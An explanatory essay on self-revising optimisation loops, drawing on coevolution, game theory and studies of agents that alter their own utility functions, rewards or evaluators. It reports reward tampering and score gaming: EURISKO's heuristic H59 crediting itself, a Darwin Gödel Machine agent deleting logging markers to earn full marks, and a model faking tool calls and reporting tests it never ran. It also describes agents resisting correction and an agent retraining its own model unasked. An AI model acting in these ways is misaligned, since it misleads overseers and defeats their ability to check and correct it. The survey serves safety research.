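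A cycle can also be hard to recognise from a record of wins, because a strategy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that the observer has only partly seen. Balduzzi and colleagues note that someone who has seen only rock and paper will draw different conclusions from someone who has also seen scissors. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) adds that oscillation can distort selection by making strong strategies look weak when the loop tests them at a bad point in the cycle.

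Intransitivity does not always prevent progress, though. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analyse a fixed loop that endlessly makes small random changes to its current candidate, keeping each new version only if it beats the old one. In one game, each candidate is a pair of numbers. The game compares two candidates on the number where their values are closer, and the higher value wins. The pair (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), which beats (2, 1), which beats (0, 0).

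Funes and Pujals prove that the loop still makes steady progress on this game. Half of the winning changes raise both numbers. The other half raise one number a little and lower the other by more, but averaged over all winning changes, both numbers rise. The loop wanders without direction only if the winning changes average to zero. The result is worse if the average change points towards candidates that lose to the starting point. Each new version then beats its predecessor, yet its probability of losing to early versions approaches 1.

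These proofs assume that the pattern of which changes win and which lose is the same around every candidate. This may not hold for a program that rewrites its scoring, so its average direction may change during the run.

Comparing new candidates with more of their predecessors can reduce cycling. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Each round produced a new champion that had trained against earlier champions. When champions trained against up to ten predecessors instead of only the last one, there were 77 per cent fewer cycles in which one program beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. With either setting, later champions also beat or drew with a larger share of human-written programs they had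 not trained against.

Core War programs can overwrite their own code during a match, but the loop that evolves them stays fixed, so these cycles arise in ordinary search. Longer memory does not always fix the problem. Funes and Pujals prove that in a perfectly balanced game, the loop still wanders even if each new candidate has to beat several previous generations.

The evidence from coevolution therefore shows that cycling is an old failure, but the timetable program still lost a guarantee when its scoring became editable. Before that, it could accept at most 80 swaps. The designer of a coevolutionary loop chooses from the start to score candidates against each other, and never had such a limit.

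### When must such a run end?

Game theory gives an exact condition, and it applies with or without self-revision. Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match while Ben wins if they differ. If both show heads, Ben gains by switching to tails. Ann then gains by switching to tails, Ben by switching back to heads, and Ann by following him. After these four moves, both show heads again. The rules never change, but each move is a gain for a different player from the last, just as each step in the timetable example is a gain on a different score.

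Some other games cannot cycle like this because they have a *potential function*, a single score for the whole arrangement that rises whenever a player makes a move that benefits them. For example, if two drivers each want a road to themselves, either will leave a shared road for an empty one, so the number of drivers with their own road rises with every such move.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that in a finite game, every series of improving moves ends if and only if there is a function that scores each arrangement so that every improving move raises the score. If the function exists, no arrangement can recur, because its score would have to be higher than it was before. Conversely, if every series ends, we can construct the function by scoring each arrangement by the length of the longest series of improving moves that leads to it. Each improving move then raises the score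 by at least one.

The same reasoning applies to a self-revising loop with finitely many states. If every change the loop accepts raises some fixed score on those states, it must eventually stop accepting changes. The score need not appear in the loop's code. No such score exists for the three packages, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

A designer can create a potential function by limiting the number of times the program may edit its scoring. Suppose there are 1,000 possible timetables and the program may make three edits. The edits divide the run into at most four stretches of fixed scoring, each with at most 999 accepted swaps, so the whole run can accept at most 3,996 swaps. The potential function is the number of edits used, followed by the current score.

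If the set of states can be infinite, it is easy to find a score that always rises, such as the length of the log. But the log can grow without limit, so this score does not prove that the run will end. Everitt and colleagues similarly observe that, in the standard model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility to doing whatever that policy would do. So a loop that we can describe as maximising something may still never halt or may fail to serve its target.

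Some loops can cycle even though a path to a stable point always exists. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* covers games in which improving moves can cycle, although some series of improving moves leads from every starting point to an equilibrium, where no player can gain by moving alone. It reports that a rule forbidding certain moves can guarantee convergence in such games. Bland's rule similarly prevents the simplex method from cycling by restricting its moves.

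The timetable program could stop if it were able to move from A to B's timetable while still counting idle hours. No other timetable has fewer idle hours than B's, so the run would end there. To guarantee this, the designer could forbid any change that alters the timetable and the scoring together. But changing only the scoring leaves the timetable as it was, so it can never produce a strict gain by the old scoring. The program would therefore halt without ever revising its scoring, even when a revision would be a real correction.

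Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, in *Dynamics in near potential games*, note that simple improvement dynamics do not converge to an equilibrium outside special classes of games. They study games that are close to having a potential function, on the intuition that these should behave similarly to potential games. Their approach might apply to a self-revising loop whose edits barely change its scoring, but someone would first have to show that the edits stay small over the whole run.

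### What can the loop's actions reach?

In a real system, the state has to include everything the loop's actions can change, including parts the designer never meant it to change. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. In both cases, an ordinary physical action changes how the machine will act later. By contrast, if their agent has only one policy available, it is a standard agent that cannot modify itself.

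In September 2026, the security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes a controlled test of a coding agent with a routine repair task. Without being told to, the agent retrained and replaced the language model used by both the application and future copies of itself.

To decide whether a loop is self-revising, we have to check its permissions as well as its code. If the timetable program can write only to the timetable file, its scoring stays fixed and the limit of 80 accepted swaps holds. But suppose the candidates are programs that generate timetables, and they run with permission to write to the folder where the scoring is stored. One of them could then change the scoring, and the limit would no longer hold, even if the loop's code stayed the same.

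## What goes wrong when a loop can change its target?

The timetable program can change its target if it has permission to edit the brief that it derives its scoring from. Whether it uses that permission depends on how it evaluates a future in which it follows a different brief. Most of the theory on this question concerns *agents*, programs that predict the results of their possible actions and choose the one with the highest expected utility. An agent's utility function is its written target, and the theorems on self-modification below assume that the designer wrote the right one at the start.

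### Why an agent might protect its target

Omohundro expected agents to protect their utility functions because they judge any change by the utility function they already have. By this reasoning, the book-loving agent in one of his examples would resist an arsonist who tried to give it the goal of burning books. He also expected such agents to state their goals explicitly, because later versions will also modify themselves and need a clear statement of what to preserve.

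Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a theorem (Proposition 4). In his model, the agent uses its current policy and the history so far to choose both an action and the policy that will make the next choice. It chooses the pair with the highest expected utility, discounting later utility at a constant rate, and keeps its present policy if that ties for best. Hibbard proved that this agent never changes its policy, and concluded that it will not choose to change its utility function either.

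The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that, after some history, switching to a rival policy would be worth more than staying with the present one. If both policies take the same action now, the rival's advantage must come later, so after some next observation the rival must pick a better pair of action and successor than the present policy does. But the present policy, by definition, picks the best available pair after every history, so there is no such rival.

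Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, but this assumption does not hold in Omohundro's exception for threats of retaliation. Suppose the agent's utility is 10 if it is left in peace, 2 if it is attacked, and 1 if it is attacked and strikes back. An opponent who can read the program sees that the agent will not strike back, and attacks. If the agent adds a preference for revenge to its utility function and lets the opponent see it, the opponent does not attack, and the agent gets 10 instead of 2 by its original utility function.

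Omohundro's other two exceptions, which he thought unlikely, also fall outside the theorem. In the first, an agent has the odd goal of maximising the time its stored utility function has the value zero, which it can achieve only by overwriting the function. This goal can't exist in Hibbard's model, where utility depends only on actions and observations. In the second, an agent deletes parts of a very large utility function to save storage, but the model includes no penalty for using storage.

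### Three agents at a chessboard

Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent must be like for Omohundro's argument to work. They used a version of their model in which each action selects the agent's next utility function instead of its next policy. Every utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the values of all steps from now on, multiplying each value by a discount factor once for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.9, a value of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. A value of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the most any future can be worth.

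Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which calculate this sum differently:

- The *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The *ignorant* agent judges by its current utility function, and predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes in itself.
- The *realistic* agent also judges by its current utility function, but predicts that a changed agent will act differently.

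Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its utility function returns the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace this function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that sensible play gets an average reward of 0.6 per move. With the constant function, the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose that its average reward falls to 0.1.

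| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for its current move, plus 0.9 × 1 for an endless run of later moves that each earn 0.1 under the old function.

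Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. For any discount factor, always choosing the constant function is optimal for this agent, because every step then has the highest possible value. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will play after the switch, because it judges that play by the new function too.

According to Theorem 15, self-modification makes no difference to the value that an ignorant agent calculates. Suppose two plans differ only in one self-modification. The agent expects the same observations and later moves from both, and its utility function does not depend on modifications, so it values the plans equally. It may therefore change itself for no reason, or damage its own circuits by accident.

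Theorem 16 shows by induction that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. The theorem assumes that the first policy is optimal by the original utility function. Suppose the policy at some step is also optimal. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one of them has a lower expected utility than the original policy, and an optimal policy would not pick it. The successor it does pick is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's own successor.

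This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which relies on the agent keeping its current policy when there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proposition also holds for ignorant agents, since they stay the same if they change only for a strict gain. But a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties. It can still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster while making the same moves. The theorem covers only the histories the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations it will never bring about.

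The timetable program does not plan ahead, but it too must use either the old brief or the new one to judge an edit to the brief. If its acceptance gate scores the present timetable by the new brief, the program behaves like the hedonistic agent. If the gate uses the old brief, the timetable's score stays the same, so a gate that requires a strict gain rejects every edit. A gate that also accepts ties accepts good and bad edits alike, as the ignorant agent does. To behave like the realistic agent, the program would have to predict the timetables it would produce under the new brief and score those by the old one.

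With its function frozen, the hedonistic agent plays chess and earns its 6. An ordinary agent that starts with the constant function plays as aimlessly as the hedonistic agent does after the switch, which rules out sense (a). This is a failure in sense (b) because the hedonistic agent has lost a guarantee. As long as the function stays fixed, an agent that maximises its own expected utility also does as well as possible by the function its designer chose.

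This may also be a failure in sense (c), because a changed agent might try to stop anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility. They add that a changed agent might equally be indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to each outcome. They also concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, since these agents maximise the quantity that measures performance. The difficulty is building such an agent. The theorem assumes an agent that knows exactly which of its actions will modify it, and they leave the case of an agent that has to learn this for later work.

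### Faking the reward

The chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it sends a reward of 1 after every move. Its utility function would still be "the latest reward", which values a steady stream of 1s at close to 10, so the realistic agent has a strong incentive to do this. Theorem 16 does not rule out such tampering, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because it concerns the utility function and not the reward signal that goes into it. Freezing the utility function would not help either. An ordinary agent would also tamper with the signal if its moves could alter the chess program, so a changeable target is not the cause.

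Hibbard proposed basing utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead of on its raw observations. In one example, the agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches a variable in the environment. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can replace its view of the variable with a signal of its own making. If it watches the real variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. It keeps watching because faking the signal would force it to guess every time, which averages only 0.5.

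Hibbard supports the proposal with two such examples but gives no general proof. He notes that an agent in a perfectly predictable environment would stop gaining from observation once it had learned the rules. The method also needs a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that matches something in whatever model the agent learns.

### What a protected target costs

By Theorem 16, the agent preserves its first utility function even if that function was the wrong one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) considers someone who tries to change a chess robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. If the chess agent in the table spends half its time on checkers, it gets 0.3 per step from chess instead of 0.6, and its future is worth 3 instead of 6. Under its current function, the designer's correction is a loss of 3, so the agent has the same reason to resist it as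 to resist sabotage.

This resistance does not depend on self-revision, because an agent that cannot edit itself makes the same calculation if it can foresee that someone else will edit it. The original timetable program would not resist, because it does not predict anything, and the school can stop it and correct the brief. Foresight therefore makes an old failure, the pursuit of a badly chosen target, harder to undo.

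A realistic agent may also stop exploring. Suppose the chess agent plays its best-known move nine times in ten, earning 0.6 on average, and otherwise plays a random move, earning 0.2 on average. It averages 0.56 per move, so it expects 5.6 in total, compared with 6 if it never explored. It therefore turns exploration off and never discovers an opening that would have earned 0.8. Here the agent keeps its target but revises its search policy, and freezing the exploration rule would keep it exploring.

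Designers might try to prevent this by forbidding the agent to edit itself. Omohundro thought that a capable system would try to get around the ban. It could build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or run changeable code on top of the code it may not touch. Another version of the idea is a utility function that penalises every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues object that it would also penalise useful changes, such as faster code, and that it is hard to write a function that exempts only those.

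### Targets that an agent has to learn

Designers often cannot write down the right utility function and want the agent to learn it. *Value learners & wireheading* discusses a design that Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent starts with several possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each a probability based on what the agent has done and observed. It evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would have if that future came about.

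The article explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at the office, and the drone can find out which for a small penalty. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.1. The drone's current utility function is an equal mixture of "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the office", so delivering to either place is worth 0.5. Asking first would reduce this to 0.4, so a drone that decides by its current function never asks. If it decides by the function it will have after the answer, asking first is worth 0.9.

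An agent that learns its target therefore has to judge the future by a future utility function, which is what made the hedonistic agent fail. Everitt and colleagues list the same conflict among the drawbacks of realism. If learning consists of changing the current utility function, a realistic agent, which judges the future by that current function, will modify itself to stop learning.

Dewey's design avoids the hedonistic failure because the rule that turns a history into probabilities never changes. According to the article, a utility function that depends on the history in a fixed way is just another utility function. The drone's fixed target is to deliver the sandwich to wherever the customer is, and it just doesn't know the location. On this reading, value learning is ordinary search under uncertainty, and the agent cannot gain by editing its own probabilities.

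The agent may still be able to change the evidence about its target. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. It might, if it learns its target from people's answers and some answers are easier to satisfy than others. The article also warns that approximations of the design tend to resist change. A commenter gives the example of a person who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after that. Two years later, the same person will be worrying about the repayment, which spoils the plan, so the plan works better if the later self ignores everything after the original three years. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead has the same incentive to shorten its horizon by one at each step.

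### Choosing which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when an agent that learns a reward function while pursuing it can steer what it learns. They call the learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but cannot change. They call it *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

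Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. Success is easier in banking. A child who aims to be a banker will earn a reward of 10, and a child who aims to be a doctor will earn 1. What the child believes about the parents decides which kind of process this is:

- If the parents certainly agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The child only finds out what they both think.
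- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the outcome, because the choice of parent settles it whenever the two disagree.
- If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

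In the riggable case, suppose asking the mother lowers the total reward by 1, whichever career the child pursues. Asking her leads to the banker's reward function and a total of 10 − 1 = 9. Asking the father leads to the doctor's reward function and a total of 1, so the child asks the mother. But by the banker's function, asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9, and by the doctor's function, 1 instead of 0. The child's choice is therefore certain to be worse by both of the reward functions it might adopt.

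Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice. They also prove that for every riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy includes such a choice.

In the freezing test, a child whose target is frozen at either "banker" or "doctor" avoids the charge by asking the father. Neither target causes the failure on its own, just as none of the three scoring rules in the earlier timetable cycle caused an endless run on its own. However, a third fixed target, with a reward of 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, does reproduce the failure, which again rules out sense (a). The child has lost the guarantee that, for any fixed mixture of the two careers, the best plan is never certain to score worse than another plan on both.

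Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money is one square north of the start and a stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. The banker's function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that has not asked either parent gives the two functions equal weight. Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the standard learner with a "counterfactual" learner whose target is whatever the mother would say if asked.

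| Parents' answers | Standard learner's best plan | Its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother is certain to answer "banker", the standard learner has the information to predict this, but it still goes to ask her because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. The counterfactual learner goes directly to the money without asking.

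When both parents are certain to answer "doctor", the standard learner avoids asking, because an answer would leave it with 0.7 at best, while the money is worth 4.9 under its current mixture of functions. If we freeze the target at that mixture, an ordinary agent also takes the money, so by the freezing test this is the old failure of pursuing a bad target. Learning would have corrected the target in three turns, but the agent had a reason not to learn.

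In the last row, the father is nearer, so the standard learner asks him. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object and earns −0.3. The agent cannot push the average answer towards banking, but it can choose a more convenient source. In a more extreme example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the 1 if the other side wins instead. Whichever it chooses, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for the other side's win and plays to lose.

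Counterfactual learning is also a way of freezing the target. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, anything it writes there is no evidence about the target. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

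But with this method, designers give up the chance to correct the target later. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance. Realism has a similar drawback in Everitt and colleagues' model, where the agent's original target was protected from changes by both the agent and its designers. An uninfluenceable process can also have a bad target. It would still be uninfluenceable if it defined the right reward function as the opposite of whatever the mother would say.

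### When the target no longer describes anything

A designer who settles the target in advance has to define its terms. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, for the child, this means defining "asking" and "parent". Such definitions depend on an ontology, a model of what exists and how it behaves, and the agent may later replace that model with a better one. If the utility function refers to things in the old model, it may be undefined in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

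De Blanc describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent can no longer use its target to score possible futures, even though nobody has edited the target. Omohundro's argument doesn't help here, because it relies on the agent judging changes by its current utility function, which assigns no value to any state of the new model.

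De Blanc proposes to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. A good translation lets either model predict what the other predicts, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see. In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation that de Blanc's program found matches them like this:

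| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect. But suppose the original goal had been to stand on square 3. The translation then gives about 0.5 to the middle square and 1 to square 4, so the agent goes to square 4. This is right if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left-hand end". In the old corridor these were the same square, so we cannot tell from the old utility function which one the designer meant.

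Freezing the agent's model at four squares avoids the crisis, but the agent then keeps acting on a false model. De Blanc thinks an agent with a fixed ontology is too weak to be of much use. One could also define the target purely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same in any model. He rejects this because a reading is only a proxy for what the designer wants in the world, and the agent may manipulate the reading.

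The crisis can still occur when only the target is frozen, so the change of model causes it. An ordinary program can also meet an input that its evaluator was never written to score, so sense (a) does not apply. The failure fits sense (b), because the designer of an ordinary search can check beforehand that every candidate will get a score, and that check is lost when the model changes.

De Blanc suggests translating the agent's utility function, before anyone switches the agent on, into every model it might adopt. His method covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It is also a local search that stopped at several different translations when started from random points, so an agent that translated its own target this way might end up with a different target depending on where the search began.

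## What goes wrong when a loop can change its evaluator?

A loop can change how it measures progress without changing its target. The timetable program does this when it cuts the penalty for idle hours, but when it schedules lessons during lunch, it only exploits the existing scoring. In both cases the score can rise without any benefit to the school, but the school can check different things afterwards in each case.

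Suppose the program has only exploited the scoring, and its log contains every timetable it accepted. Once the staff notice the missing lunches, they can add a penalty for them, rescore the whole log and pick the best timetable in it. The old scores were misleading, but they all came from the same formula, so the log is still a reliable record of the run.

If the program revises the scoring halfway through, the scores from before and after the change are not comparable. The staff can still count the idle hours and apply either formula if the log contains the timetables. But some evidence can't be collected afterwards. Suppose the school tries out each timetable for a week, and the evaluator calculates the score from a complaints form that pupils fill in. If the program deletes the question about idle hours, complaints about them stop and the score rises. Restoring the question later does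 not recover the answers pupils would have given.

To recheck a loop's results, we need the candidates, the version of the evaluator that scored each one, and the observations used in scoring. A loop that can change its evaluator may be able to destroy any of these.

### EURISKO and the heuristic that took credit

An early case is the program Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983), which looked for new concepts and new *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that guided its search. EURISKO stored each concept and heuristic as a record with named slots. One slot, called Worth, held a rating that changed with experience. In a war game for which the program designed fleets, the worth of an energy gun started at 500, on a scale up to 1,000, and eventually fell to 100, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. Another slot named the record's creator, which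 was always Lenat at first, but heuristics created more and more of the records as the program ran.

EURISKO could often detect a bad heuristic. In one case it loosened its heuristic H12 by replacing an AND in the condition with an OR. The new version passed its first relevance test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how well each one worked.

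H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see at first what it did so well. By monitoring it, he found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 falsified the records that the rating procedure used, without changing the procedure itself. Freezing the procedure would not have stopped it unless Lenat had also frozen the list of discoverers. The false entries also made the records unreliable, because a list that names H59 and another heuristic as a conjecture's discoverers looks the same whether both contributed or only one did. To find out, someone has to watch H59 at work, as Lenat did.

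Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added to it. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

A second bug could have done more damage. During an experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first the program eliminated. Otherwise it could have deleted most of the good heuristics, whereas a bad candidate in ordinary search only wastes the time it takes to score it.

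### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model view and edit files and run commands. In each round, the loop picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The loop then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

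The loop is more likely to select agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can select any agent in the archive. A line of agents can therefore get worse for a while and still produce a strong agent later. Scores dipped twice in the line that led to the best agent on one benchmark.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a second benchmark. The underlying language model stayed the same. In a control run where the first agent wrote every modification, the gains soon tapered off. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, so its improvement was not confined to SWE-bench.

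Zhang and colleagues then tried the system on another problem. When the input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had all passed, although it had run nothing.

To detect this, the researchers had each agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them all, it could earn up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

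While modifying itself, the agent had instructions not to change the markers. It could see its own code, including the lines that wrote the markers, but not the functions that searched for them. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the score more often when those functions were visible.

In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 scored 1.67, or 5 of the 6 available points, without gaming the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried remedies such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the model's text. Agent 114, in the same run, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers that the hidden functions looked for, so they found none and gave it full marks.

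The researchers monitored code changes throughout their experiments, and the archive preserved each agent's ancestry. The edit that produced agent 114 deleted the marker lines, with a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers". Someone who didn't know about the hidden check could take this for routine tidying. The new format still recorded the name, input and result of every real tool call, so a person could have found the imaginary calls by comparing the log with the model's text. But the automatic score was wrong, and a loop that kept only the top scorer would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96.

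The agent left the scoring functions unchanged but disabled a part of the measuring system that was inside its own code. An ordinary search could have failed in the same way, because a fixed program that modifies other agents could also have deleted the markers. This rules out sense (a). The check was reliable only while every agent kept writing markers, which designers could have ensured by putting the logging outside the agents' code.

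### Agents that write their own tests

Lenat tried to keep at least part of the scoring out of the program's reach, as did Zhang and colleagues. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) studies agents that control both the work and the tests. Language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the playing program and its tests. A separate evaluation, whose results the model never saw, measured how well the program played under slightly different conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action.

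In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than a random player. GPT-5.5's Pong program scored 1.00 on the model's own tests but −21, the lowest possible score, in the hidden evaluation.

The figure of 15 slightly overstates the problem. Six of these programs scored −21 at Pong, where random play averages −20.7, so they were barely worse than random, although a program that plays at about the random level shouldn't score 1.00 either. Without Pong, the count is 9 of 28.

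Some of these agents never learned to play, and others learned but then lost the skill. In one run on Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball at a wall of bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its pass rate on the model's own tests stayed close to 1.00 throughout, so the model could not tell from them that it had discarded a better program.

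Guo and colleagues compared several rules for accepting a change. This table gives the average hidden score on Breakout over three runs for three of the models. A random player scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5.

| Rule for accepting a change | Gemini-3-Flash | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.9 | 19.1 | 7.4 |
| Tests may only become stricter | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Program must beat a trivial one | 8.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
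| The model's own tests decide, and the loop keeps the old version after a rejection | 13.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| A fixed, hidden audit decides | 30.0 | 35.1 | 15.2 |
| The same audit, with its scores shown to the model | 28.0 | 12.7 | 8.3 |

Requiring stricter tests helped little, because a model can make its tests stricter about situations that hardly matter in real play. The hidden audit runs the new program and the current one on games the model has not seen, rejects the new one if it is clearly worse, and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the model. For two of these models, most of the benefit disappeared when the model could also see the audit's scores. However, individual runs varied widely, and Doubao's three scores with the hidden audit covered a range of about 52 points.

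It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from outside evidence and how much from keeping the old version. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, four models made the same number of proposals under each of three conditions. They averaged 7.7 with no rule, 13.9 with a gate based on their own tests, and 15.4 with the audit. By this measure, the gate alone provided 6.2 of the audit's 7.7-point gain. But in the table above, the same gate did not help GPT-5.5 and made Doubao worse.

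None of the six rules freezes the tests at their first version, as the freezing test requires. If the first tests were too easy, a bad player could have passed them without any revision. The study is good evidence that tests written by the agent are unreliable, but it doesn't show that rewriting them is the cause. The audit was imperfect too. It once accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the hidden score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. A later section covers the limits of any such gate.

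### Models that judge their own answers

A language model can also serve as its own evaluator. Any training that changes the model's answers can then change its judgements too, even if no step edits the scoring directly.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three grades out of 5, following fixed instructions. The researchers averaged each answer's grades and trained the model to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest-graded one. This second model then wrote and graded the answers used to train a third.

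GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The first model won 9.94% of these comparisons, the second 15.38% and the third 20.44%. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models as judges on answers that people had ranked, and found that their judging had improved too. So in this case the evaluator got better as it changed, according to evidence from outside the loop.

However, only two rounds of training used the model's own grades, and Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off. The model also did not improve on some kinds of task, such as mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that existing methods of this kind perform poorly on mathematics.

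### Training on the majority's answer

In mathematics, a model can evaluate its own solutions by majority vote instead of grading each one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters write 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that ended in the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. The researchers then updated the model to make the rewarded solutions more likely, and held a new vote at the next step. The method needs no answer key, and it works as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

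At first the training worked well. When trained on two of the three problem sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the correct answers. At its peak, it solved roughly twice as many new problems as the original model, whichever of the three sets it was trained on.

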